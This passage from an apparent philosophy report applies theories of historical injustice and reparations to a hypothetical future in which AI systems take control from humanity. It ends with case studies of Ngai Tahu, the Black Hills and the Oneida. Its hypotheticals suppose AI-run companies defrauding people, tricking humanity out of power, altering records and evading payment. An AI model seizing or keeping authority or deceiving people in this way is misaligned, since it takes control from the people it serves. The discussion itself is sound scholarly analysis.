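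One might object that later people would consent to the wrong because they would not exist without it, as an unconscious patient would consent to surgery. Lambrecht replies that only the holder of a right can waive it, and that nobody should assume people would consent to atrocities against their ancestors. The point about waiving rights still holds for a gradual disempowerment, but the point about atrocities is weaker, because someone might well accept a few dishonest contracts in exchange for existing.

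The non-identity problem is also a weaker objection to restitution than to compensation. Butt (2013), in *Inheriting rights to reparation*, explains that compensation usually requires a comparison with a world without the injustice, whereas restitution requires only that one party has something that belongs to another. Suppose a woman's parents met at the police station where her grandmother was reporting a stolen painting. The woman would not exist without the theft, but the painting still belongs to her if she is her grandmother's heir.

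### Does the claim shrink with each generation?

Sher (2005), in *Transgenerational Compensation*, asks how anyone could owe compensation for wrongs more than a generation old, such as the slave trade. As Butt reports, Sher answers that the wrong that harms a child can happen after the child's conception.

Suppose that in year 0, a company run by AI systems defrauds Maria of her $100,000 share in her town's power station. She has to move to another town for work and meets her husband there. Their son Leo is born in year 5, and Leo's daughter Ines in year 35. Maria dies in year 60 and Leo in year 85. Throughout this time, the company refuses to return the share or pay for it.

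Neither Leo nor Ines would exist without the fraud. But Leo doesn't owe his existence to the company's refusal to pay Maria in year 6, and if it had paid, she could probably have given him a better childhood. Ines can make the same complaint about its refusal to pay Leo after year 35. On Sher's view, though, these claims weaken over time, because the more a family's position reflects its own members' choices, the less of it is the company's doing. Leo may have turned down a free place at an engineering college, for example. Sher's argument doesn't imply a particular rate of decline, but if the claim halved with each generation, Leo could ask for $50,000, Ines for $25,000 and an heir in the tenth generation for about $195.

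Butt thinks this understates what the company did. It first refused to pay soon after Leo's conception and went on refusing until Maria's last day. If it had paid her on that last day, she would have left the money to Leo with the rest of her estate, so nobody has to guess how she might have spent it over sixty years. In Butt's own example, a dying woman begs the person who injured her for the £10,000 she is due, so that she can leave it to her daughter. Butt argues that the daughter is entitled to the money.

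| | Who does wrong, and when, on Sher's view | Claim | Who does wrong, and when, on Butt's view | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | The company, by the fraud and by not paying her afterwards | $100,000 | The same | $100,000 |
| Leo | The company, by not paying Maria once he exists | $50,000 | The company, by not paying him from year 60 | $100,000 |
| Ines | The company, by not paying Leo once she exists | $25,000 | The company, by not paying her from year 85 | $100,000 |

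These figures leave out interest and any further losses. Butt accepts that the refusals also harmed Leo as a child, but Leo's claim to the full $100,000 doesn't depend on that harm.

Butt also describes a gambler who bets all his money on the number 13 every birthday and always loses. Someone who has owed him compensation for ten years might say that the gambler would have lost that money too. But if the gambler asks for it again ten seconds after placing a bet and is refused again, he has been wronged again, and the lost bet is no excuse. Butt concludes that such a debt can grow if the delay does further damage, but can't shrink.

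Butt has the better argument about a wrongdoer who knows what it owes and could pay, but Sher's view is more plausible for an innocent third party. Butt agrees that a government that had nothing to do with the fraud but wanted to help Leo could reasonably consider how well he was doing now. Even on Butt's view, each heir's share may become small. If every descendant had two children, 512 people in the tenth generation would share Maria's $100,000, but the company would still have to give up the whole sum.

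### Overlapping generations

Maria could leave Leo her share in a power station in her will, but not her say in how the town was run. Humanity's claim to have its authority restored therefore needs an argument that doesn't rely on wills, and Butt's 2006 article provides one.

Suppose 200 years ago the rulers of one nation stole a treasure from another and hid it. Someone finds it this year, and the first nation votes to keep it. A year later, about 95 per cent of the voters are the same people, so the nation is still responsible for the earlier refusal. If it votes to keep the treasure again, the new 5 per cent take part in a new wrong. After fifty years of such votes, the nation has committed 51 wrongs since the discovery, even if nobody who took part in the first votes is still alive. The annual vote represents a continuous refusal.

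The victims' generations overlap too. Someone conceived a month after the original wrong may exist only because of it, but she doesn't owe her existence to a refusal to make amends when she is twenty. If her nation is still due something, that refusal harms her as one of its members. Likewise, if AI rulers wrongly kept power from a people, they would wrong all its living members, including those born that year.

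All this assumes that the duty to return the thing still exists. During Waldron's drought, group F does no wrong by refusing to leave G's waterhole, so its refusals don't accumulate into a wrong. Butt's argument shows that a claim can outlive the people who first had it, but not that it can survive the needs and changed circumstances Waldron has in mind. In 2006 Butt also allowed that a claim to compensation might dwindle to nothing if no harm remained and the victims' descendants lost interest, though he thought an apology would remain due until someone made it. His point about compensation is hard to reconcile with the later view that the debt can't shrink.

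### Duties to people who have died

Those in charge might also owe something to the first generation itself. Meyer assumes for the sake of argument that nothing can affect the dead and that they no longer have rights. He imagines Alfred Nobel dying on a mountain and asking a friend, Barbara, to promise that his fortune will pay for a science prize. Meyer argues that Barbara still has a duty to keep her promise after Nobel's death ends his right, because the reasons that gave him the right still apply to her and everyone has an interest in being able to trust such promises.

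Meyer argues that people also care about the reputations they will have after death, so a duty to acknowledge publicly that they were victims, and who wronged them, can survive their deaths. Memorials and official days of remembrance can help fulfil it. If AI systems had tricked people into giving up control and schoolbooks said they had given it up gladly, someone would have a duty to correct the books, but that duty wouldn't give anyone authority.

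Stemplowska concludes in *Duties to the Dead* that the living can sometimes reduce an injustice to the dead by fulfilling wishes that outlast them. If a thief steals a novelist's manuscript, returning it to the publisher removes an obstacle to her ambition, even if she has died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* denies that the living have duties of justice to the dead, though it accepts other moral duties to them.

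Suppose Maria's generation wanted above all for their grandchildren to govern themselves. On Stemplowska's view, restoring control could reduce the injustice to Maria as well as to Ines. But Stemplowska, who would like her daughters to speak to her every week when they are adults, recognises that her wish may not give them a duty to do so, because it would limit their autonomy. Similarly, the wishes of the dead couldn't oblige their descendants to govern, and would at most strengthen the case of descendants who already wanted to.

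### A wrong that has not stopped

In an abstract reproduced in Turtle Talk's *Douglas Sanderson’s “Against Supercession”*, the legal scholar Douglas Sanderson argues that Waldron overlooks colonial wrongs that people are still committing against Indigenous people. Lambrecht gives Sanderson's example of Canada, where measures that began long ago still subordinate Indigenous governments to the federal government. Murdock also regards settler colonialism as continuous, and objects that the supersession thesis helps to fix Indigenous nations in "an irrecoverable chronological past".

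In Butt's argument, a taking is followed by refusals to put it right, but for Sanderson and Murdock, the taking hasn't ended. Their description fits the taking of authority better than the taking of property. A thief can steal a painting and leave it in a cupboard, but rulers have to keep making decisions and enforcing them. If AI systems had no right to rule, they would wrong people each time they made or enforced a decision.

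Waldron can reply that F is still drinking G's water too, and that the question is whether this is still unjust. He is right that calling something a continuing injustice doesn't prove that it is one. But the description does change what those in power have to justify. They would have to give people alive today a reason to accept their rule other than how long it has lasted.

The political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev prefers the term enduring injustice, meaning injustice that has roots in the past but matters because it persists and seems likely to continue. *Enduring Injustice*, a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, praises his argument that, because resources are scarce, a theory of reparations built around one group's historical claims can't be extended to every group without conflicting with fair distribution now. The review also discusses his view that ordinary liberal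 measures may be unable to end some enduring injustices. People who had equal votes but were permanently outnumbered by AI systems might be in that position. The history would then be useful as evidence, since a century of failed reforms would suggest that they needed some form of self-government as well as votes.

### Is humanity a group that can hold a claim?

Butt's argument about nations requires a victim that outlasts its original members. He borrows the philosopher Peter French's idea of a "conglomerate collectivity", an organisation that remains the same organisation while its members change. For example, an orchestra founded in 1850 can still be the same orchestra today even though all its first players are dead.

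Humanity has a common ancestry and an unbroken history, but it has no constitution or procedure for making decisions. It does contain many groups, such as towns, peoples and states, with the continuity needed for a claim to outlast its first holders. Most of what this report calls humanity's claim is therefore better understood as many claims held by individuals and by these smaller groups. The rest, such as a say in civilisation's long-term course, seems to belong to everyone together.

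Heyd (2024), in *Group (Non) Identity and Historical Justice*, argues that appealing to groups doesn't avoid the non-identity problem. Some groups, most clearly African Americans, were created by the wrong itself. Others existed before it but have since changed so much that their members are attached to the group as it is now, not as it was then. Waldron similarly points out that a tribe can keep its name while its character and functions change.

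The first difficulty doesn't apply to humanity, which existed long before AI. The second is more serious. After 500 years of AI-made culture, people might have little in common with their ancestors except biology. This could weaken their claim to inherit things that earlier people held jointly, such as a national archive, but it would matter much less to their claim to a say in government, which doesn't depend on being like the people of 2026.

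Sceptics also doubt that anyone can pick out the right claimants. Wheeler (1997), in *Reparations Reconstructed*, objects that history contains too many wronged groups, and that appealing to them makes everyone both a victim and a wrongdoer. According to Oxford University Press's summary of his essay, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues that reparations require an identifiable claimant and an identifiable liable party, and that too many people can present themselves as a victim's descendants. If the wronged group is humanity, nobody has to prove their descent, because every human belongs to it.

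But the group would then include the founders of AI companies and others who had helped bring about the disempowerment. Truccone (2024), in *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, points out that members of a wronged group sometimes collaborate in the wrong. Collaborators could reasonably expect a vote in a restored democracy like anyone else, but it would be much harder for them to claim a share of resources they had helped take.

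Nobody now has authority to speak for the whole species. The United Nations represents governments, and after a gradual disempowerment AI systems might run many of those. A person could still ask for her own vote back, a town could ask for its power station back, and people could choose an assembly to speak about what they had held in common. The lack of a spokesperson wouldn't cancel humanity's claim, just as a baby can own a house before she can talk. It would even protect the claim somewhat, because nobody would be entitled to sign it away.

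### Takers that do not die

In colonial cases, the people who took the land are dead as well. AI systems that took control might still be running centuries later, or might have left copies and successors. Either would affect several of the usual reasons for letting old claims lapse, though this is speculation, and companies now replace their models often.

Unlike the descendants of New Zealand's settlers, a system that had taken control itself, remembered doing so and still held power could not say that it took nothing. Its survival would also allow Butt's argument about inheritance to apply to later generations. Butt notes that the deathbed example is of limited use for the distant past, because the same wrongdoer must owe both the victim and the heir. A human wrongdoer might outlive one generation of victims, but the company that defrauded Maria could still be refusing to pay her heirs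 in the tenth generation.

Exact copies with the same memories would presumably share responsibility, though copying shouldn't multiply the debt. A thousand copies of a system that had to repay $100,000 would together owe $100,000.

Successors are a harder case. Butt imagines a plague that kills every adult in the guilty nation except those who have just turned 18. It might be unfair to blame the survivors for a refusal in which they had no part. Human generations don't replace one another all at once, but an operator could replace every AI system in a government overnight, and the new systems would have had no part in any earlier refusal.

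AI systems that replaced the original ones might still have to give back what they held. Butt thinks an heir inherits debts along with an estate, up to the estate's value. Meyer holds that a state can remain liable as a legal person after the officials who did wrong have died, and the same could be true of a company whose AI systems had all been replaced. Garner's *A troubled inheritance* (2024) compares some accounts of historical justice to a lawsuit over a decades-old chemical spill, in which the plant's current owners owe reparations to the town's present inhabitants. The new AI systems would be blameless when they took over, but they would commit a wrong of their own if they then knowingly refused to return what they owed.

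What they knew would therefore matter. Butt also describes a car thief who loses her memory overnight, finds the car outside her house in the morning and assumes it is hers. She still has someone else's car, but she isn't knowingly keeping it. An operator could cause a similar loss of memory by deleting an AI system's logs.

If the logs survived, the record could be far better than any that colonized peoples have had. Courts reject some old claims because witnesses have died and documents have disappeared. Nearly complete records of contracts, messages and decisions would solve much of that problem. They could show which of a hundred towns had sold their power stations freely, which had lost them to fraud, and who Maria's heirs were. But the AI systems in charge might also keep the records, so people would need copies that those systems couldn't alter.

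Even perfect records could not show whether Maria would have sold her share in year 1 if she hadn't lost it in year 0. The political philosopher Janna Thompson, whom Butt quotes, says "there is no fact of the matter" about such things where human choice is involved. This is more of a problem for calculating compensation than for returning the share.

If those who took control still existed and good records survived, this could therefore remove the excuses that the wrongdoers are dead, that the present holders are innocent and that nobody can prove what happened. People who relied on AI-run hospitals would still have needs, as would AI systems created after the taking. Those later systems would also raise a non-identity problem, since many of them would never have existed if humans had kept control. Waldron remarks that trying to recreate a world without the injustice gives no guidance on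 how to treat people who exist only because of it, "short of putting them to death". If the later systems had interests that counted morally, a just restoration would have to leave room for them.

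## What would still be owed if restitution were not?

Suppose a company run by AI systems seizes a town's power station, and after fifty years circumstances have changed so much that the company may justly keep it. That change doesn't obviously excuse the seizure, or the fifty years in which the company held the station unjustly and paid nothing.

### Debts that outlast the duty to return

In his 2022 reply to critics, Waldron limited supersession to restitution. He wrote that a claim to get the thing back can lapse, but a claim to compensation for the wrong can't, a distinction he had not drawn so clearly before. He divided the compensation into three kinds. The first is for the original wrong and resembles the damages a court awards for a trespass. The second is for delay and resembles interest, because someone who owes damages and doesn't pay owes more for keeping the victim waiting. The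 third is for unjust dispossession that continues. Because the injustice keeps happening, a further sum falls due for each period.

After supersession in year 50, the company holds the station justly, so keeping it is no new wrong and adds no new sum for dispossession. The company still owes the sums for earlier years, with interest until it pays.

Waldron gives no figures, so suppose the company owes 100 for the seizure and 10 at the end of each year of unjust possession, with compound interest at 3 per cent on whatever it hasn't paid.

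| What the company owes | Year 50 | Year 100, if the claim to the station lapsed in year 50 | Year 100, if it never lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for the seizure | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Years of unjust possession | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Interest for late payment | 966 | 6,267 | 6,895 |
| Total | 1,566 | 6,867 | 7,995 |

Supersession in year 50 reduces the debt in year 100 by only about 14 per cent. Interest makes up over nine-tenths of what remains, so the size of the debt depends mostly on whether old wrongs should bear interest and at what rate. Without interest, the company would owe 600 in both year 50 and year 100.

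The table leaves out the price of the station. The company is now entitled to keep the station, so making it pay the full price would be restitution in another form. The town therefore gets money for fifty bad years and nothing for the years after, even though it will never get the station back. Waldron also doesn't say whether the company owes anything for lost opportunities, such as a factory that cheap power might have attracted. He has long doubted that anyone can work out what people would have chosen to do.

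### Does this fit the rest of Waldron's view?

Lukas Meyer and Timothy Waligore argue that Waldron's model fits badly with what he has always said, that justice should focus mainly on present people and present costs, because the model would create many more claims based on the past than he realises.

The figures in the table support them. If the station is worth 1,000 in year 100, the company owes nearly seven times as much as it would lose by giving the station back. If the town's claim lapsed because other people had come to depend on the company's earnings from the station, making the company pay 6,867 would hurt those people more than returning the station would. Waldron could reply that debts must also give way to need, but then claims to compensation can be superseded after all, at least until the debtor can afford to pay. If he insists on payment, much of who has what today will depend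 on the past.

Meyer and Waligore suggest that the model makes more sense as partial supersession, in which history no longer entitles the town to its station but still affects how people share other things. According to the University of Graz's *About the project*, they extended their analysis of supersession from restitution to compensation. Partial supersession makes the model coherent, but it requires Waldron to give the past more weight than he seemed willing to in his earlier work.

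Loewe's more forward-looking approach would compensate people for how the past affects them now. That would fit Waldron's general attitude better. It would also give little money to people who were comfortable under AI rule, however badly the company had treated their grandparents.

### Claims from injury and claims from wrong

Harrison reached a similar conclusion about restitution a year before Waldron's reply by asking what each kind of claim requires. The rightful owner of a stolen thing can demand it from whoever has it, even if losing it did the owner no harm. Reparation, in Harrison's sense, requires an injury, a wrongful act that caused it, and redress from the wrongdoer. The wrongdoer still owes something even if a neighbour's gift makes up the victim's loss.

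Most forms of reparation leave the occupants where they are, so the settlers' need for somewhere to live does not rule them out. Harrison mentions reserved posts in government, a fund that the wrongdoers pay into, and public help for Maori groups to buy land within their original holdings when it comes up for sale.

Harrison also warns against treating redress as a single package that lapses if one part is ruled out. Full redress might include an apology, years of public education and a massive transfer of land. If present needs rule out the transfer, a government could still apologise and start teaching the history at once, and this might change attitudes enough to make a transfer possible later. Similarly, if a disempowered humanity's claim to run the power grid were dormant, AI systems could begin with the redress they were able to give.

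It is less clear that reparation guarantees anything material. When Harrison's two groups of stranded explorers have to live on one bundle of resources, any transfer from the group that did wrong might kill some of its members. Harrison then proposes a sincere public apology instead. Harrison also accepts that later generations could lose their claim to reparation if resources ran down so far that those generations would have been just as poor without the theft. They might still have a claim to restitution as rightful owners, so a claim to reparation doesn't always last longer than a claim to restitution.

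Lambrecht accepts Harrison's distinction but objects to making injury a condition of redress. That condition raises a problem about causes as well as the non-identity problem. If the townspeople are poor in year 100, the seizure may have made them so, but a flood in year 30 or a bad mayor in year 60 might have made them poor even without it. Counting every contributing cause would make wrongdoers liable for too much. In one of Lambrecht's examples, a trespasser parks across someone's driveway, so the owner has to take a bus and is wounded when terrorists attack it. The trespasser owes something for blocking the driveway, but surely not for the owner's wounds.

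Lambrecht's own approach, which bases the claim on the wrong itself, avoids this problem too. What the wrongdoer must do depends on why the act was wrong, and money is owed where it is needed to create the situation that ought to have existed. But Lambrecht says the model doesn't determine how much anyone should pay. Calling a claim "supersession-proof" means only that some redress is still owed, and that redress might be large or might amount to an apology.

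Lambrecht's best example of substantial redress comes from Sanderson, who argues that taking Indigenous land also violated a people's right to develop its own political institutions. A state that can't return the land could still restore that right, because land and self-government are different things. If AI systems took authority itself, restoring self-government would be restitution, which they would no longer owe. They could still offer other kinds of authority. If people couldn't yet run a continent's power grid, for example, they might get full control of schools and town planning, including some powers they never had.

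Lambrecht's argument also explains why a guaranteed income might be a poor substitute for self-government. Reformers can give everyone enough of one good, such as income, even though the original wrong concerned a different one.

### Acknowledgement

Waldron has argued since 1992 that people should remember historic injustices even if supersession has occurred, and that symbolic payments may be due. One of his examples is the payments the United States made to Japanese Americans it had interned during the Second World War. Under a 1988 law, the government apologised and paid each survivor $20,000. Many had lost homes and businesses worth far more, but Waldron sees the payment as a way to publicly recognise what the government had done. It isn't clear how such payments relate to the damages for the original wrong that he described in 2022, or whether one payment could serve as both.

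Harrison argues that an apology matters because wrongdoers treat their victims as lesser beings and need to take that back sincerely. AI systems could write a moving personal apology to every human on Earth in an afternoon, with almost no effort, and nobody could tell from the words whether the apologies were sincere. Sacrifices, such as opening the archives or giving up a power, would be better evidence. If AI systems can't be sincere at all, the apology would have to come from the people who built, owned or profited from them. Meyer argues that members of a continuing society may want to take part in such public acts even if they did nothing wrong, because they identify with what their society has passed down to them.

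### Does the debt grow or shrink?

At 3 per cent interest, compounded annually, a debt of 100 grows to about 438 after 50 years and 1,922 after 100. A town's claim to money could therefore grow while its claim to the station faded.

*How Far Back Should We Go?* (Cowen 2002) shows how much such sums depend on the interest rate. A loss of $1 billion two hundred years ago, compounded annually, comes to $369.4 billion at 3 per cent and $17.3 trillion at 5 per cent. Debts can also exceed the wealth available to pay them. Cowen cites estimates that Hungary's entire national wealth was no greater than the value of the property confiscated from Hungarian Jews in the Second World War.

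Whether a growing debt would matter to humanity depends on how fast the economy grows. Suppose AI systems owe people 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and the debt grows at 3 per cent a year. If wealth grows at 1 per cent, the debt will equal all the world's wealth after about 235 years, and no sensible theory of justice could require payment. If wealth grows at 5 per cent, which is modest for an economy run by AI, the debt will fall to about 0.15 per cent of the total within a century, even though the amount owed rises every year.

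The counterfactual method avoids fixed interest by asking what the heirs would have now if the wrong had never happened. Cowen points out that a family robbed of a million dollars five generations ago might have spent most of it within a generation or two anyway. The method can be applied to Maria, who lost a $100,000 share in a power station to fraud. What her heirs would have in year 100 depends on guesses about the family's habits:

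| If the family had | Its heirs would have in year 100 |
|---|---|
| Earned 3 per cent a year and spent 5 per cent | $13,000 |
| Earned 3 per cent and spent 3 per cent | $100,000 |
| Earned 3 per cent and spent nothing | $1.92 million |
| Earned 5 per cent and spent nothing | $13.15 million |

The highest figure is about a thousand times the lowest. Taken literally, the method can also give zero, since Maria's heirs would probably not exist without the fraud. Cowen considers it morally problematic to pay the heirs nothing for this reason, or to pay nothing to refugees from the Nazis who later became millionaires in America.

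When Norway compensated Jews for stolen property after the Second World War, it calculated each survivor's share as if the Nazis had not murdered their relatives. The only survivor of a family of eight received just a seventh of what the head of the family had owned, because the others would have inherited the rest. Ordinary inheritance law would have given the survivor everything.

Someone also has to choose which alternative to compare with what happened, and Cowen argues that no evidence can settle that choice. If the company hadn't defrauded Maria, it might have offered her a fair price, or it might have built a better station next door and made her share worthless. One option is to use the best thing the company could have done, but moral theory often doesn't determine what that was. Cowen concludes that payments should usually be small when the loss is this poorly defined.

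Cowen also doubts that heirs have much of a claim. Suppose a fascist government robs a rich man who was about to buy a diamond for far more than anyone else would pay. The seller loses a windfall, but few people would say the government owes the seller compensation. Cowen thinks heirs are in a similar position unless the theft has left them without basic necessities, and even then they should get only enough for a decent life. That exception would help people in an absolute disempowerment but hardly anyone in a relative one. If Butt is right about repeated refusals to pay, however, the heirs have a claim of their own.

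A debtor might also argue that the victims made their own losses worse. Miller (2024), in *Compensation for Historic Injustice*, accepts that victims' behaviour is relevant in principle but urges great caution because there are several exceptions. These include cases where the wrong destroyed the victims' capacity to act as a group, or left them with psychological traumas that led to poor decisions. The first exception could often protect humanity's claims, since people who had lost control of their institutions would have had few ways to respond together.

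A better measure might be what the wrongdoer gained. Cowen argues that anyone who counts the returns the victims would have earned should also count the returns the wrongdoer's side did earn. Someone whose great-grandfather stole a fortune and squandered it may owe less than someone who inherited the fortune with a century of profits. Such gains are usually hard to trace, but an AI-run company with complete accounts could show what it had earned from Maria's share, and nobody would need to guess how her family would have lived. It would still be difficult to separate what the share contributed from what later inventions did, and the measure would understate the victim's loss if the theft made no profit.

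### Paying for lost control

None of these methods gives a price for self-government, but courts and legislatures do put prices on lost freedom. In the United States, federal law allows up to $50,000 for each year of wrongful imprisonment, or $100,000 for each year on death row. Nobody thinks these conventional sums match the value of a lost year, but they are better than no compensation.

Suppose a similar convention gave every person $1,000 for each year of unjust AI rule. With eight billion people, that would be $8 trillion a year, or roughly 7 per cent of what the world economy now produces. Fifty years would cost $400 trillion before interest. But if the economy had grown tenfold, the yearly payment would be well under 1 per cent of output, and AI rulers could treat it as a small fee for staying in power. Paying wouldn't make their rule just, any more than paying a hostage by the day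 makes a kidnapping just. And if circumstances later made their rule just, Waldron's model would add no further yearly sums, even though people would still lack control.

It may also be unclear who should pay. AI systems might own nothing, in which case the companies that ran them would have to pay, and the cost would fall on their human shareholders. If pension funds owned 30 per cent of those companies, people would be paying, through their pensions, about 30 cents of every dollar they received. If the systems responsible no longer existed and had left no company or estate, nobody could make reparation in Harrison's sense, and people could only hope for help from others.

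A more serious difficulty is that the debtors would control the means of payment. A thief whom a court orders to pay a victim can't take the money back, but AI systems that ran the courts, the currency and the power supply could pay everyone $1,000 and then raise each person's electricity bill by the same amount. People could rely on the payment only if it came with some power to protect it, such as a veto over taxes and prices, or ownership of enough computers and power stations that they didn't need those run by the AI systems. Money for training engineers and auditors would also help, and might revive a dormant claim to govern. Compensation for lost control would therefore have to include some control to be worth much, even if the duty to restore full authority had lapsed.

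## What has happened to the claims of peoples dispossessed long ago?

Waldron's thesis is about what justice requires, so no court case can prove or refute it. But if he is right, and if courts and governments respond to justice at all, old claims should tend to fail where circumstances have changed greatly and succeed where they haven't, however many years have passed. Four well-documented cases give some idea of whether this happens.

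### Ngai Tahu

Ngai Tahu, the South Island people whose losses Waldron discusses, gave up their land mostly through sales. The preamble to the New Zealand Parliament's *Ngāi Tahu Claims Settlement Act 1998* lists ten purchases by the Crown between 1844 and 1864. The Waitangi Tribunal's *The Ngai Tahu Report* (1991) counts eight, because it treats the three Banks Peninsula purchases as one. In the largest, Kemp's purchase of 1848, the Crown bought 20 million acres for £2,000, according to Christchurch City Libraries' *Te Kerēme*.

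Forty leading members of the tribe signed Kemp's deed, but nobody had defined or surveyed the land they were to keep, according to the newspaper article *Ngaitahu S.I. land grievance 138 years old* on Papers Past. A judge later called 14 acres a head a liberal allowance, then completely changed his mind, according to an official report of 1888 on the National Library of New Zealand's website. The Crown was also slow to provide the promised schools and hospitals that had helped persuade people to sell. Both sides agreed to these deals, but one side made them unfairly and then failed to honour them. Deals like these are one of the likelier ways for humanity to lose control.

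The tribe first protested in 1848, and its leaders kept petitioning for the next 150 years. Some official inquiries dismissed the complaints after a brief look, but those that investigated in detail generally found them valid. In 1944 Parliament tried to settle the matter without consulting the tribe. Papers Past's *More than $2M lost by Maori trust board* reports that the settlement set payments of $20,000 a year for 30 years, and that the government agreed in 1974 to continue them in perpetuity. The amount was fixed, so inflation kept reducing its value.

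A 1985 law change let the Tribunal investigate grievances going back to 1840, and Ngai Tahu filed their claim the next year. In 1991 the Tribunal found largely in their favour. Both sides had asked it to establish what had happened and leave them to negotiate the remedy. The Otago Daily Times' *1991* (1991) reported that the Tribunal did not recommend returning land in Otago, although it thought some compensation was necessary. More generally, the Tribunal thought the Crown should have restored enough land for the tribe's future development.

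Under the 1998 settlement, Ngāi Tahu received $170 million in cash or land, according to *Ngāi Tahu settlement* in Te Ara, the government's online encyclopedia. This was about $5 for each acre they had lost. The settlement also confirmed their ownership of pounamu, or greenstone, which Māori use for tools and ornaments, according to the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor. The deed of settlement, available on Te Tari Whakatau's *Ngāi Tahu* page, also covers high-country sheep stations and places for gathering food. The Crown apologised unreservedly, and Ngāi Tahu write in *The Apology* that they value this partly because it confirmed that a claim carried by seven generations had always been valid.

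By then the South Island's population had grown from a few thousand to about 900,000. The settlement took no private land, and the Crown kept its sovereignty. This is close to what Waldron would recommend, since he opposes returning titles and powers of government to their original holders but supports acknowledgement. Whether he would consider the land and money a matter of past wrongs or of fair shares now is less clear. The Tribunal appealed to both, finding that the Crown had broken its promises and thereby left the tribe too little land to live on or to take part in the new economy.

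### The Black Hills

The Sioux, a group of peoples from the northern plains of the United States, have refused much of the money they won in court. In the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868, the United States promised them a reservation that included the Black Hills, a mountain range in what is now South Dakota. The treaty required three-quarters of the adult men to sign any later sale. An army expedition confirmed in 1874 that the hills contained gold, and miners poured in. According to a later account by the U.S. Supreme Court, President Grant secretly decided that the army should stop resisting the miners.

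The government offered $6 million for the hills, but Sioux leaders refused to sell for less than $70 million. In August 1876 Congress voted to stop feeding the Sioux unless they gave up the land. By then many of them depended on government rations, and the army took the weapons and horses of those who surrendered after that year's war. Only 10 per cent of the men signed the resulting "agreement", but Congress enacted it in February 1877.

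No court could hear the Sioux claim to the Black Hills until Congress passed a special law in 1920. The Sioux lost in 1942 and tried again after Congress set up the Indian Claims Commission in 1946. The Commission first rejected the claim, but in 1974 it found that the United States had taken the hills without fair payment. The next year an appeal court wrote of a "ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings", yet ruled that the 1942 judgment prevented the Sioux from receiving interest. Congress removed that obstacle in 1978. The government that had taken the land therefore had to give its permission several times before the Sioux could win.

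In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the value of the Black Hills in 1877, with interest at 5 per cent a year. In *Sioux Nation of Indians* (1979), the U.S. Court of Claims had added $450,000, without interest, for gold that trespassers removed before the government took the land. News reports often put the total at $102 million, but the U.S. District Court for the District of South Dakota gave it as $105,994,430.52 in *Different Horse v. Salazar* (2011).

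That total implies simple interest, which is paid only on the original sum. Five per cent of $17.1 million is about $855,000 a year, or $88.4 million over just over 103 years. Interest compounded annually would have brought the award to about $2.7 billion, or 25 times as much.

All eight tribes entitled to the award have passed resolutions against distributing it, because they believe that taking the money would end their claim to the land. PBS (2011) reported that the fund had grown to well over $1 billion, and quoted Ross Swimmer, a former federal trustee for American Indians, as saying, "They didn't want the money. They wanted the Black Hills." The Oglala, one of the eight tribes, have opposed a journalist's request to disclose the balance. Tribal leaders fear the figure would increase pressure on them to pay the money out (Nauman, *Black Hills still not for sale*).

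Some members do want the money. In the 2011 case, 19 named plaintiffs asked for their share, but the judge ruled that the claim belonged to the tribes as political bodies and that no individual owned part of it. This rule protects a minority or a future generation from losing its land because everyone else accepted individual payments. It also means that a poor member cannot take cash instead of waiting for land that may never be returned. Humanity has no comparable political body, so AI rulers might find it easier to buy people off individually.

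It is unclear whether refusing the money preserves any legal right to the hills. In *Oglala Sioux Tribe of the Pine Ridge Indian Reservation v. United States* (1981), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, dismissed a suit for the land itself. It held that Congress had made the Claims Commission the only route for such claims, and the Commission awarded only money. A bill to return federal land in the hills, first introduced in 1985, never passed either house.

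The refusal has kept the political claim alive, though. It is also strong evidence that the Sioux still care about the hills, because people who were merely used to demanding them would probably have taken a billion dollars by now. Many Sioux still live nearby and regard the hills as sacred, so their attachment doesn't come only from campaigning.

Mines, towns and a large tourist industry have grown up in the Black Hills since 1877, and evicting the residents of Rapid City would be hard to justify. But more than a million acres are national forest, which the federal government could hand over without taking anyone's home. Native News Online's *Black Hills Not for sale* reports that all nine federally recognised tribes in South Dakota support drafting a new bill that would return such land and exclude private property. On Waldron's reasoning, the claim to the forest should be much stronger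 than the claim to the city, but United States law has so far treated them alike.

### The Oneida and the cost of delay

The Oneida of New York found it easier to get land back than to regain authority over it. They once held about six million acres. In 1788 they ceded most of this to the state and kept a reservation of about 300,000 acres. A 1790 federal law barred anyone from buying tribal land without federal approval, but New York kept buying it. By 1920 the Oneida had 32 acres left.

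In 1997 and 1998 the Oneida Indian Nation bought several plots of land that it had last held in 1805. It bought them on the open market in Sherrill, a small city inside the old reservation. The tribe argued that it now had both ownership and its old sovereignty, and so owed the city no property tax. In *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation of New York* (2005), the Supreme Court rejected this argument by eight votes to one.

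Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's majority opinion drew on three old legal doctrines. Under laches, people who wait unreasonably long before going to court can lose their remedy if the delay would make it unfair to others. Under acquiescence, people who have long gone along with someone else's control can't later dispute it. Under impossibility, a court will not order something that has become impracticable. New York and its towns had governed the area for two centuries, nearly everyone living there was non-Indian, and the Oneida had not sued to regain their land until the 1970s. If they could revive their sovereignty by buying back land one property at a time, local government would have to work around scattered exempt plots.

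Ginsburg distinguished having a right from being entitled to a particular remedy. The Court did not find that New York's purchases had been lawful, and in 1985 it had allowed the Oneida to claim damages for one of them. The ruling therefore made their claim to sovereignty unenforceable in court, but did not show that the claim had been superseded.

It was also harsh to blame the Oneida for the delay. They had brought a claim to the Indian Claims Commission in 1951, and the Supreme Court first made clear in 1974 that federal courts could hear their suits against New York's counties. Justice John Paul Stevens, the lone dissenter in City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation (2005), argued that only Congress could take away the tribe's immunity from local tax.

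The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, went further in 2005, ruling that laches could also defeat a claim to possess land. It overturned an award of about $248 million to the Cayuga, neighbours of the Oneida. In 2010 it dismissed Oneida claims that, according to the State of New York, concerned more than 250,000 acres. The Oneida Indian Nation of New York asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, objecting that "equitable considerations" had blocked money damages too, but the Court declined.

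In the 2010 case the appeals court considered how much time had passed, how disruptive the claim would be and how far it would upset the expectations of people who had nothing to do with the original wrong. It did not consider whether the Oneida themselves had been unreasonably slow. Bentham, too, was concerned with protecting settled expectations, but in this case they were so settled partly because the state had broken federal law for so long without anyone stopping it.

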